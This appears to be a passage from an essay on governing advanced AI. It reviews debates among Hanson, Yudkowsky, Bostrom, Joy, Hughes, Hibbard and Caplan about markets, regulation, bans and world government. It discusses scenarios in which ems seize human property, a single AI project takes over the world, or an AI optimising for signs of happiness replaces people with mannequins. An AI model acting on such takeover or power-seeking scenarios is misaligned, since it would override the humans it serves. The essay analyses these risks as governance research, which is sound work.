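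Still, Hanson's argument depends heavily on the assumption of weak regulation. Governments today restrict who may build houses, practise medicine or cross a border, and they might restrict copying too. Hanson argues that ems would flourish wherever the rules were loosest, and that those places would then outgrow everywhere else. That is a political forecast, and readers with more faith in governments will find it less convincing. Danaylov could more easily have defended the claim that Hanson's view of governments influenced what Hanson thought likely.

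### Would machines respect human property?

Hanson's proposal depends on this more than on anything else. The day after recommending law over values, he answered readers who thought robots would simply exterminate humans. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), he asked why people today do not rob and kill retirees, who are weak, own a lot and no longer work. He gave three reasons besides kindness:

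- Organising the attack would be costly, so the victims would need to own enough to make it worthwhile.
- It would make the next such attack easier, and everyone else would wonder whether they were next.
- Retirees are closely connected to other people, so they would hear of the plan early, resist it and have allies.

*The Age of Em* adds that ems would grow old and retire too, as their minds became less flexible. Retired ems would need the same legal protection as humans, so working ems would hesitate to weaken it.

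Hanson made this argument on the condition that robots stay well integrated into society and gain power gradually and peacefully, obeying the law at each step. A local takeoff would violate that condition, so people who expect one have little reason to accept the argument.

Even without a takeoff, Hanson's forecast makes integration difficult. A typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human. An hour's conversation with a human would last nearly six weeks for the em, so friendships between humans and ems would be rare. Humans would also live far from em cities, and Hanson had said that violence is more common between groups separated by geography and culture. Humans would rely on capital for their comfort, and owning a large share of it would make them worth robbing. By the time their share became too small to be worth stealing, they would have lost most of their influence.

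Caplan used the difference in speed to estimate the risk that ems would seize human property. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, he put the annual risk at about 40 per cent, because so many generations would pass in one human year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, or one every ten subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. With 25-year generations there would be 40 a year, and the risk would be 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 per cent a year and 87 per cent over ten years. Hanson could reply that the chance per generation is much lower than 0.5 per cent, or that a law becomes harder to overturn once it has lasted for centuries of em time. But he would need the chance to be extremely small for every generation, because humans would have to survive them all.

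*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another response on LessWrong, traced the dispute to why agents enforce the law. Law protects the weak because anyone who attacks them must face a much stronger group that is committed to enforcing it. The protection fails if most of that group, weighted by power, changes its mind. The commitment may survive among machines if it comes from something any group of agents would share, such as the fear of being next, but it may not if it comes from empathy or conformity. Ems would inherit both traits from the people they were copied from. Other kinds of AI, including those now being built, might have neither, so Hanson's case is weaker for them.

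The historical evidence is mixed. Rich and elderly people live safely among stronger neighbours, but settlers and their governments repeatedly broke treaties with native peoples once they no longer needed them as allies or trading partners. Fear of being next did not stop them because they saw a clear line between themselves and their victims, and machines could see a similar line between themselves and humans.

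### Bostrom's investment model

Bostrom, who had coined the term "singleton", later explored a much more market-based arrangement. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he considered leaving the development of human-level AI to private companies whose shares people all over the world could buy. A government would set rules for responsible development. He compared this model with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN.

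The proposal is attractive because most of the institutions it needs already exist. Courts know how to enforce shareholders' rights, and investors in many countries already own parts of foreign companies. A national programme might give one government control of the technology and leave other countries with nothing, which would give them a reason to race or to sabotage the programme. If their citizens and pension funds owned shares in the company developing the technology, they would benefit from its success.

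The model spreads profits more widely than power. People need savings to buy shares, so those without any would be as badly off as in Hanson's economy unless someone gave them a stake. Small shareholders have little say in how a company behaves, as Hanson told Caplan's readers, and its host government could change the rules or seize the company. The model is also compatible with a singleton. If one of these companies built a superintelligence that outstripped every rival, its shareholders would own part of the most powerful organisation in the world, but only as long as that organisation recognised their shares.

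## The case for democratic regulation or a ban

Three early writers thought AI and other dangerous technologies should be governed by ordinary democratic politics, where voters can tell a government to regulate a company even if they own none of its shares. Bill Joy wanted the world to give up some research altogether, while James Hughes and Bill Hibbard wanted governments to regulate it. Hughes and Hibbard wanted both powerful public agencies and a mass movement to keep those agencies honest, so they don't fit a simple contrast between world government and markets.

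### Joy's call to stop

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) explains how a conversation in a hotel bar changed his mind. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him there that people would become robots or merge with them, and gave him part of a draft book. The passage that troubled Joy most describes a world in which machines do every job better than people. People may gradually let the machines make all the important decisions, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Or a tiny elite may keep control of the large systems and have no further use for everyone else.

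Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning. Joy's essay, one of the most prominent early warnings about AI, thus contained a clear description of power concentration, although Joy proposed a remedy for a different problem.

That problem was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or a robot might make copies of itself. Joy also feared, as Bostrom later did, that a single person could cause a catastrophe, because knowledge alone would be enough to build the new technologies. Joy thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030.

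Joy rejected the idea of building defences. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic alternative he saw was *relinquishment*, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

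Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are then easy to copy, so the country was safer if nobody invented them. Joy admitted that his own case was harder, since companies were developing the new technologies for profit and the civilian and military uses were hard to separate. Enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would need an ethical oath and the courage to report colleagues. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

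### Would a ban fail, or require tyranny?

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought them impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to the breadth of the ban. Engineers in every industry are trying to make things smaller, for example, so a government could not close nanotechnology down as a single project. He argued that a broad ban would deprive patients of new treatments and push the research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it.

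He did support "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree not to build machines that could replicate in the wild, and a replicator might have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server before making each copy. He also accepted regulation and computer-assisted police surveillance. The two men disagreed mainly about how much to prohibit. In 2005 they together condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

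Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, saying the harm they had done was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. This is weak evidence, because programmers improved their defences after seeing early viruses, but people might not survive an early mistake with a machine that consumes the biosphere.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop these technologies. Joy had partly conceded this by predicting a loss of freedom. But the objection also applies to regulation, because an inspector has to search as many buildings to find unlicensed laboratories as to find banned ones. When the equipment is common, as with Bostrom's bomb made of glass and a battery, enforcing either kind of law becomes oppressive.

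Many critics still make the simpler objection that countries will not agree to a ban. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that no major power will give up AI development while its adversaries continue. Recent proposals for a treaty against superintelligence face the same difficulty.

### Hughes's social democracy

Hughes wanted people to have the technologies that Joy wanted to give up. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg: Why Democratic Societies Must Respond to the Redesigned Human of the Future*, Hughes argued that these technologies could reduce biological and social inequality if public institutions controlled the risks and made access fair. Governments would pay for research, and universal health care would cover improvements to healthy bodies and minds as well as treatment for illness. The technoprogressive programme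 also came to include a shorter working week and a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

A basic income would help people who owned nothing, whom Hanson's advice about investing could not help. Even Moravec, who expected robots to replace humanity, saw a use for such transfers. Joy quoted his prediction that robot industries in a completely free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live, but that taxes could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time. This would require governments to remain strong enough to tax the robots' owners.

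Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, accepted that Joy's fears were realistic enough to justify dramatic action, but he rejected the ban. Governments had never completely prohibited a technology with valuable peaceful uses, he argued, and researchers would need to study the dangerous technologies to defend against people who ignored the ban. The same research could protect people from natural epidemics and asteroids, so giving it up might be riskier over several decades than continuing. Hughes also pointed out that the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that Joy admired.

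He proposed international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Companies would pay a special tax to fund research on safe designs and defences, because he thought investors could not profit from preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. An international authority would register machines that make DNA, and reviewers would check some scientific papers before publication. When critics said these measures would stifle science, he replied that most twentieth-century innovation had come from large, regulated laboratories.

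Hughes thought inspecting buildings would be pointless for AI, since the research could happen anywhere on the internet. He suggested that the groups that fight computer viruses could also watch for machine minds, which he thought might emerge spontaneously from the network. The most advanced AI systems instead need huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a laboratory in a garage. He was more perceptive in expecting that programming a machine with a fixed moral code would work about as well as moral education does for humans, so he wanted failsafes as well.

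Hughes supported his case with a history of arms control that consists mostly of failures. International inspectors could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate, the treaty on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the United Nations could not stop the killing in Darfur. This history is good evidence against Joy's ban, but it is nearly as good against the agencies Hughes himself proposed. He knew people would call them quixotic, and answered that a global movement would have to force governments and companies to accept them, as earlier campaigns had won laws on toxic chemicals and dangerous cars. He also thought democracies would be better at detecting threats because their unions, campaigners and journalists can raise an alarm. But the earlier campaigns could point to people who had already been hurt, while Hughes wanted the new rules in place before anything had gone wrong.

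### The saviour machine

Hughes thought the Singularity Institute had given up on politics of this kind because its members believed governments were too slow and stupid to help. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Hughes (2008) compared modern hopes and fears about technology with *millennialism*, the belief that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. He argued that this belief distorts people's judgement of catastrophic risks and of what to do about them. He classed the institute's millennialism as messianic, since a small, almost monastic group intended to build a machine that would save everyone from hostile machines. He regarded this plan as magical thinking.

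Hughes's comparison of Yudkowsky's followers to medieval peasants awaiting a messiah does not show that Yudkowsky's plan was wrong. Yudkowsky relied on a small team because he expected a local takeoff, so Hughes needed to show that a local takeoff was unlikely. Hughes's complaint is stronger if AI took decades to develop or a large company built it first, because the institute had very little to say about what governments should do in the meantime.

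### Hibbard's critique

Five years earlier, Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote *Super-Intelligent Machines*, had made a similar complaint in less religious terms. He argued with Yudkowsky on SL4, the mailing list that, according to Maisonneuve (2010), essentially was the Singularity Institute in its early days.

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected to the institute's confidence that the best researchers would lead the most advanced projects and could be trusted to make AI Friendly. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, and thought the owners would decide what the AIs valued. Companies would choose profit and governments political and military power. He argued that the institute's guidelines would not restrain these owners, who could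 give undefined words such as "good" and "valid" whatever meaning suited them. He therefore called for a regulatory agency backed by a strong public movement.

This was a very accurate forecast of who would own the technology. Large companies now own the most capable AI systems and spend many billions of dollars on the computers that run them.

Hibbard also criticised the institute's politics. He accused it of contempt for the democratic process and the general public, and said it reminded him of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. He found it ironic that movements could claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary humans. The institute shared the libertarians' opposition to regulation, but Hibbard did not call it libertarian in the critique. His complaint was one people usually make about revolutionaries, that a small group thought it knew best.

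Yudkowsky replied the next day that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to make it represent all of humanity fairly, and would be wise enough to do so. Anyone who wanted an AI to serve a narrow interest would not understand the subject well enough to succeed, and might destroy the world by accident. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He added that programs owned by powerful organisations, if they could not rapidly improve themselves, were not the kind of AI he worried about, and that he might write off disputes about them as ordinary politics.

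His argument requires technical skill and good character to go together, and he gave little reason to believe that they do. Many brilliant physicists have built weapons for governments they did not choose. His argument also leaves out AI that is powerful enough to change who rules a country but not powerful enough to escape its owners' control.

### A law with a number in it

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds, saying that nobody had ever managed it. Hibbard replied with a draft regulation under which any machine that could learn and could perform at least 10^15 operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only value. That threshold was about 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he used as an example. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices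 and body language. People could apply for exemptions for harmless programs.

In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines. In the looser version, private projects could apply for licences, and inspectors would join their design teams. Police would look for secret projects through informers and hardware, since chip factories are few and hard to hide. Powerful chips would detect when someone had linked too many of them together and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Treaties would ban military use of the most powerful learning machines, and an international body would coordinate inspections.

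Hibbard's numerical limits are now out of date. He thought chips capable of 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for ordinary users, but many home computers now exceed that, and a single specialised AI chip can exceed his limit for a whole machine. An agency enforcing these limits would have had to keep revising them. The idea of controlling AI through chips has lasted much better, and MIRI's draft treaty depends on it.

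Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's goal, arguing that a machine that valued signs of happiness might drug everybody, or replace people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" once it was strong enough. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom, health and useful work, just as a baby's simple liking for its mother's warmth grows into love. He said that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

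Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. A machine may know that a mannequin is not a person and still prefer mannequins if they score higher on whatever its builders trained it to value. Hibbard's law would have required a dangerous design, and Yudkowsky said it showed how democracies could make fatal mistakes. However, Hibbard said that professionals would need to improve his draft, and a flaw in one draft does not show that legislators could never write a good law.

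Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how quickly machines would improve. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, so the public would notice and demand action. He thought regulating AI research in 2003, when nothing approached real intelligence, would be counterproductive. He agreed that regulation would come too late if machines improved as suddenly as Yudkowsky feared.

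In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed the removal of the undefined terms from Yudkowsky's next design but said that it still neglected politics before the Singularity. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, that he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that accurately learned the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominated everyone else for them. He called this the *political risk* and thought it a harder problem than the technical risk. Muehlhauser shared the concern but was unsure which problem was harder, and he doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated.

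### Insiders, outsiders and influence

Joy had the largest audience but was the furthest from the circle of early AI risk thinkers. He had spoken at a 1989 nanotechnology conference held by Drexler's institute, but he wrote for the general public and had co-chaired a presidential advisory committee on information technology. The director of an American supercomputing partnership reported that Joy's article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his warnings on CNN (Karin 2000). Seven years later, Hughes judged that Joy had strengthened campaigns against biotechnology and nanotechnology but had hardly affected what governments did.

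Hughes was an insider who helped to lead the World Transhumanist Association, and his own surveys suggested that his politics were common among its members. He and Bostrom also founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in the mid-2000s. Even the people he criticised gave him a hearing. Bostrom co-edited the book in which Hughes criticised the Singularity Institute, and Hughes spoke at Oxford's conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008.

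Hibbard was a regular critic on the circle's mailing lists and later wrote technical papers for its AI conferences. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), he complained that no speaker at a public meeting about the Singularity favoured regulation, and named Hughes as the obvious choice. He also sent the organisers a question for Yudkowsky, asking whether the institute meant to take over the world before governments had time to react. Hughes spoke at the Summit the following year and said that machine minds were very likely within fifty years. In 2012, Hibbard admitted that he had not been very effective at reaching the wider public. His web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists letters about AI that he sent to the New York Times in 2017, which the newspaper did not publish.

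Donors to the early AI risk circle, including Thiel and the philanthropists who drew on Bostrom's work, mostly funded work other than regulation or a ban. Yudkowsky eventually came to support international control of AI chips, which Hibbard had recommended to him twenty years earlier. Hibbard had mainly feared that a superintelligence's owners could control it, while Yudkowsky came to support chip control because he feared that nobody could.

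## Is competition or central control the greater danger?

Hanson and Yudkowsky, like most of the writers in the four positions, feared different dangers mainly because they expected different things to happen. Much of the disagreement comes from three factual questions: whether one AI project could suddenly pull ahead of all the others, whether anyone could ever remove a bad world government, and whether rivals can restrain themselves without an authority above them.

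### Could one project outrun everyone else?

The 2008 debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better tools, and enters other industries only when its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

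Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to building tools that would put a small team far ahead of everyone else. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools could improve one another, and he had skilled people working on the idea for years. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few big ideas won't give a small team a large lead, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community.

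Yudkowsky preferred the precedent of the human brain, which had let one species take over from the rest. He argued that an AI, unlike Engelbart's team, could redesign its own mind. In Hanson's summary of this forecast, an AI might go from much stupider than a human to much smarter in less than a week.

The argument became political at the end of November. Yudkowsky had described a state whose researchers are software. They are one day ahead of everyone else's and within hours are running a million times faster than people. Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private company.

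In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson replied that this kind of talk could itself be dangerous. He defined a total war as one in which each side believes that the other wants complete victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. A side that believes this stops cooperating and puts everything into winning, which may force its opponent to do the same, so he called total war "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He argued that people can describe any big technology as a war, because each has winners and losers, and that governments have wasted a lot of money on races that somebody said they had to win. He added that most rivalry happens within systems of peace and property, where the winners rarely do others much harm, and that anyone who thought AI was different needed to explain why.

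Yudkowsky said he would never have used such an inflammatory phrase. He said he was describing a technology that gives one party the option of taking over, and that a party with that option need not hurt anyone. He asked how writing a computer program could be a declaration of total war on the world, when he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket. Hanson answered that announcing your AI will take over the world sounds like a declaration of war to everybody else. If the AI could not do it, the announcement might start a serious conflict for nothing.

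In an earlier comment on "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape, each of which calls for a different policy. This distinction is probably the most useful idea in the exchange.

| Landscape | What happens to the leader | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | It cannot dominate, even if nobody shares discoveries | Rely on trade and law, and discourage talk of a decisive race |
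| Somewhat steep | It dominates if developers keep secrets, but not if they share | Agree to share, and avoid frightening rivals into secrecy |
| Cliffs | One more discovery may let it take over, even after everyone has shared | Stop everyone before the cliff, or make sure the first AI over it has good goals |

He pointed out that Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy works only on the somewhat steep landscape. He thought nanotechnology probably fit that landscape and AI probably fit the one with cliffs.

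He also asked Hanson what he would do if large, sudden jumps were real. Hanson first said that in a total war he would fight for himself, or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky did not consider this a plan. But Hanson also accepted that if AI could improve that fast, and nobody could prevent all the other attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to build a friendly AI first. On those assumptions, he said, he "might well" join Yudkowsky's coalition. Hanson, the leading defender of competition, could therefore have worked for a singleton if he had expected AI to improve that fast.

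By December 2026, Hanson looked right that the leaders would stay fairly close together. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models from closed developers.

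These comparisons cover only publicly available models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap between the companies is harder to judge.

But how much a lead matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. The table represents ability as a single quantity that doubles at a steady rate, a simplification that Hanson distrusted.

| Time the leader takes to double its ability | Its advantage after a three-month head start |
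|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

At least one leading company is making faster progress. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Yudkowsky had this kind of feedback in mind, although a doubling of speed is far from a takeoff within a week. If every company speeds up equally, a three-month gap will contain twice as much progress as before, and if only the leader speeds up, the gap will also grow in months.

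Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In 2008 Hanson listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors level, so secrecy about how to speed up research is a reason to trust his forecast a little less.

AI has thus become very capable without any single project leaving the others far behind, which counts against the idea that a small team will surprise the world. But we can't infer from this what will happen once AI does nearly all the research. James Miller, another guest in the debate, had suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky might be describing different periods, a competitive one followed by a sudden jump. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* still treats it as a serious possibility that the first project to build human-level AI will become a de facto world government, though one alternative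 it lists is that competitors soon catch up.

The best evidence would come from repeatedly measuring what several companies' internal models can do as AI takes over more of their research. Hanson's supporters should change their minds if the leading company's models get further ahead at each measurement, and Yudkowsky's supporters should change theirs if the other companies keep up even as progress becomes much faster.

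### Would a bad world government ever end?

Bostrom had conceded that a bad singleton might last forever. The economist Bryan Caplan explained how this could happen in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008).

Caplan's figures for civilians killed by the worst governments of the twentieth century are about 20 million for the Soviet Union, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Maoist China. But their totalitarian periods were fairly short, and he asked whether this was inevitable or lucky.

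He found little evidence that cruelty or poverty had ended them. Only foreign armies could remove the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure while starving millions of people. Their successors made the changes. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control.

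According to Caplan, totalitarian rulers' successors softened mainly because they could see that free countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see those countries in person. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas, and in the long run its neighbours would become strong enough to overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have nothing better to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival.

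Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to make a totalitarian government last longer, because police states already keep ordinary people under control. He saw a greater threat to these governments in secret sceptics who rise to the top. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep sceptics out of the ruling party, and life extension might let one dictator rule indefinitely. If he was right, the global authority in Bostrom's plan for a vulnerable world is more dangerous than the surveillance.

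AI could also solve the succession problem. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AI systems need not age or die, and that people could copy them and perhaps reset them if their goals drifted. A civilisation could use such systems to preserve a good decision for a very long time, but a dictator could also use them to preserve a regime.

Caplan gave his own probabilities that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000.

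| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

He admitted that these were guesses, and they do not quite match his text. If a single world state carries a 25 per cent risk and the overall risk is only 5 per cent, the chance of a single world state can be at most 20 per cent. But he wrote that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If the chance of a single world state were 50 per cent, the overall risk would be at least 12.5 per cent. The figures might still be consistent if he expected most world governments to leave separate countries in place.

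Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but might not stay that way, and if it didn't, no free countries would be left outside it. Bostrom also suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent the country from keeping its monopoly long enough. His argument therefore assumes no local takeoff. If there is one, keeping the world divided into many countries will not protect anybody, since the leading project could overrule them all.

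He worried that exaggerated fears of disaster might persuade people to accept a world government, and asked them to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He conceded that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small risk of tyranny would be the lesser evil. In a 2008 Econlib post, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, and that the only threat in the book that gave him pause was nuclear war. But as one of his readers pointed out, he ranked tyranny above AI without showing that the risk from AI is small.

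A tyranny might also be bad at preventing the catastrophes people created it to prevent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan observed that people in such regimes are afraid to report bad news. But Stalin developed nuclear weapons very quickly once he decided they mattered.

Hanson worries more about decay than terror. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that ecosystems and competitive industries keep improving, while the organisms and firms within them age. Large computer programs age too, because each change adds connections between the parts and makes the next change harder, until somebody writes a replacement from scratch. Old things do not have to renew themselves as long as new ones can replace them, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it. In *The Empire Bias*, he adds that financial losses soon threaten an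 inefficient firm, but a state can be inefficient for much longer before it faces war or revolt. He thinks a world government would be even more inclined to grow too large and interfere too much.

Decay of this kind might not require a formal world government. Hanson points out that countries' policies on medicine, finance, nuclear power and much else have already converged, probably because officials and experts dislike straying far from the international consensus. But he does not claim to know whether global governance will behave more like an ecosystem or an ageing organism. He asks whether keeping it simple and dividing it into fairly independent parts would be enough to prevent decay.

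Caplan's and Hanson's arguments partly undermine each other. If large governments decay, a tyrannical one should eventually collapse rather than last forever. But if it governed the whole world, its collapse could be a disaster for everyone at once.

Hanson later saw a greater danger in a world government that was also competent. He had invented *futarchy*, in which people vote on what they want and betting markets predict which policies would achieve it. If it worked as well as he hoped, governments would become much more competent and probably larger. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a worldwide futarchy could have the wrong goals and be very good at preventing rivals from rising, while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction. He explains in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that he wants less government mainly because he thinks existing governments are not very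 competent and coordination problems are not that severe. Both are factual claims, so evidence could change his mind.

People who favour a singleton can reply that it need not be uniform or stagnant. Bostrom thought a singleton could be as varied inside as a liberal democracy. Assadi adds that a single world authority could still use competition deliberately, with businesses competing for customers and politicians for votes.

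This reply deals with Hanson's worry better than Caplan's. The provinces of a world federation could still compete for residents and learn from one another's policies. But they could not rescue anyone from a central government that had turned bad, because that government could abolish them. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to defeat any internal threat to its supremacy, so a world government that its provinces could overthrow would not be a singleton.

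*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks stable tyranny below the most urgent problems because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. These obstacles are reassuring if conquest would take decades, but a local takeoff could achieve the first step very quickly.

North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without liberalising, which suggests that a closed regime can manage succession for at least a few generations. Supporters of a singleton should worry more about permanent dictatorship if a regime begins screening its officials by machine and then goes through several more successions unchanged, even though its leaders know how people live elsewhere. Caplan's supporters should be less worried if closed regimes liberalise when they have no richer neighbours to envy. They should also reconsider if a large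 union of states with its own army repeatedly loses votes and court cases to its member states and obeys the results.

### Can rivals restrain themselves?

Even people who fear a world government may want one if the alternative is worse. Bostrom thought that without a singleton, competition might gradually eliminate leisure, art and perhaps consciousness. Assadi uses the broader term *evolutionary future* for any future, good or bad, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

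His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they usually won when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. This happened without anyone deciding that the world should become agricultural, and nobody could have organised everyone to stop it.

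Competition seems weaker today. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. But competition may be weaker only because most people now live well above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on the most competitive practices. If growth and invention eventually slow, selection may catch up.

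Assadi finds three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing through agreements between independent powers.
- A strong defensive advantage would let communities ignore their competitors, because nobody could conquer them.

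A world government might form voluntarily or through conquest. Assadi points out that industrialisation raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. But if the country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would reach only about 76 per cent. That would be three times the largest share any country has today, though wealth alone might not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it aims at Seoul give it far more influence than its output suggests.

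Coordination can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot along every day, so everybody had a turn at the best places. They monitored one another and needed no outside force. Countries also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government to make them.

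Rival states also often cannot show how strong or determined they are without helping an enemy, and they cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Technology might help with both problems. Reliable lie detection could reveal whether a leader was bluffing, governments could put down large deposits that they would lose if they broke a treaty, and two countries could jointly build machines to enforce an agreement.

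But technology can also help people cheat. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest but was not. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, which would let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by reading one another's code. Assadi doubts this, because the inner workings of a large neural network may be nearly as hard to read as those of a brain.

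The line between coordination and a singleton is also blurred. Assadi asks whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). If every great power agreed on some rules and could reliably enforce them everywhere, Bostrom might call the result a singleton. The practical question is whether members could still leave or resist if the arrangement went wrong.

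A strong defensive advantage is the clearest alternative to a singleton. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands did not have to compete with farmers. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies from each other in the same way. But a defensive advantage would protect everyone equally, including a ruler who tortures captive minds, which is why Yudkowsky objected to impregnable communities. It would also have to last, and to arrive before people had sacrificed what they valued.

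If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability must be at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts the chances of these conditions failing at 50, 60 and 70 per cent gets a risk of at least 21 per cent. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future, but someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance of being met, even after the others have failed, gets a lower bound of only 0.8 per cent. The real risk could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. The calculation also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

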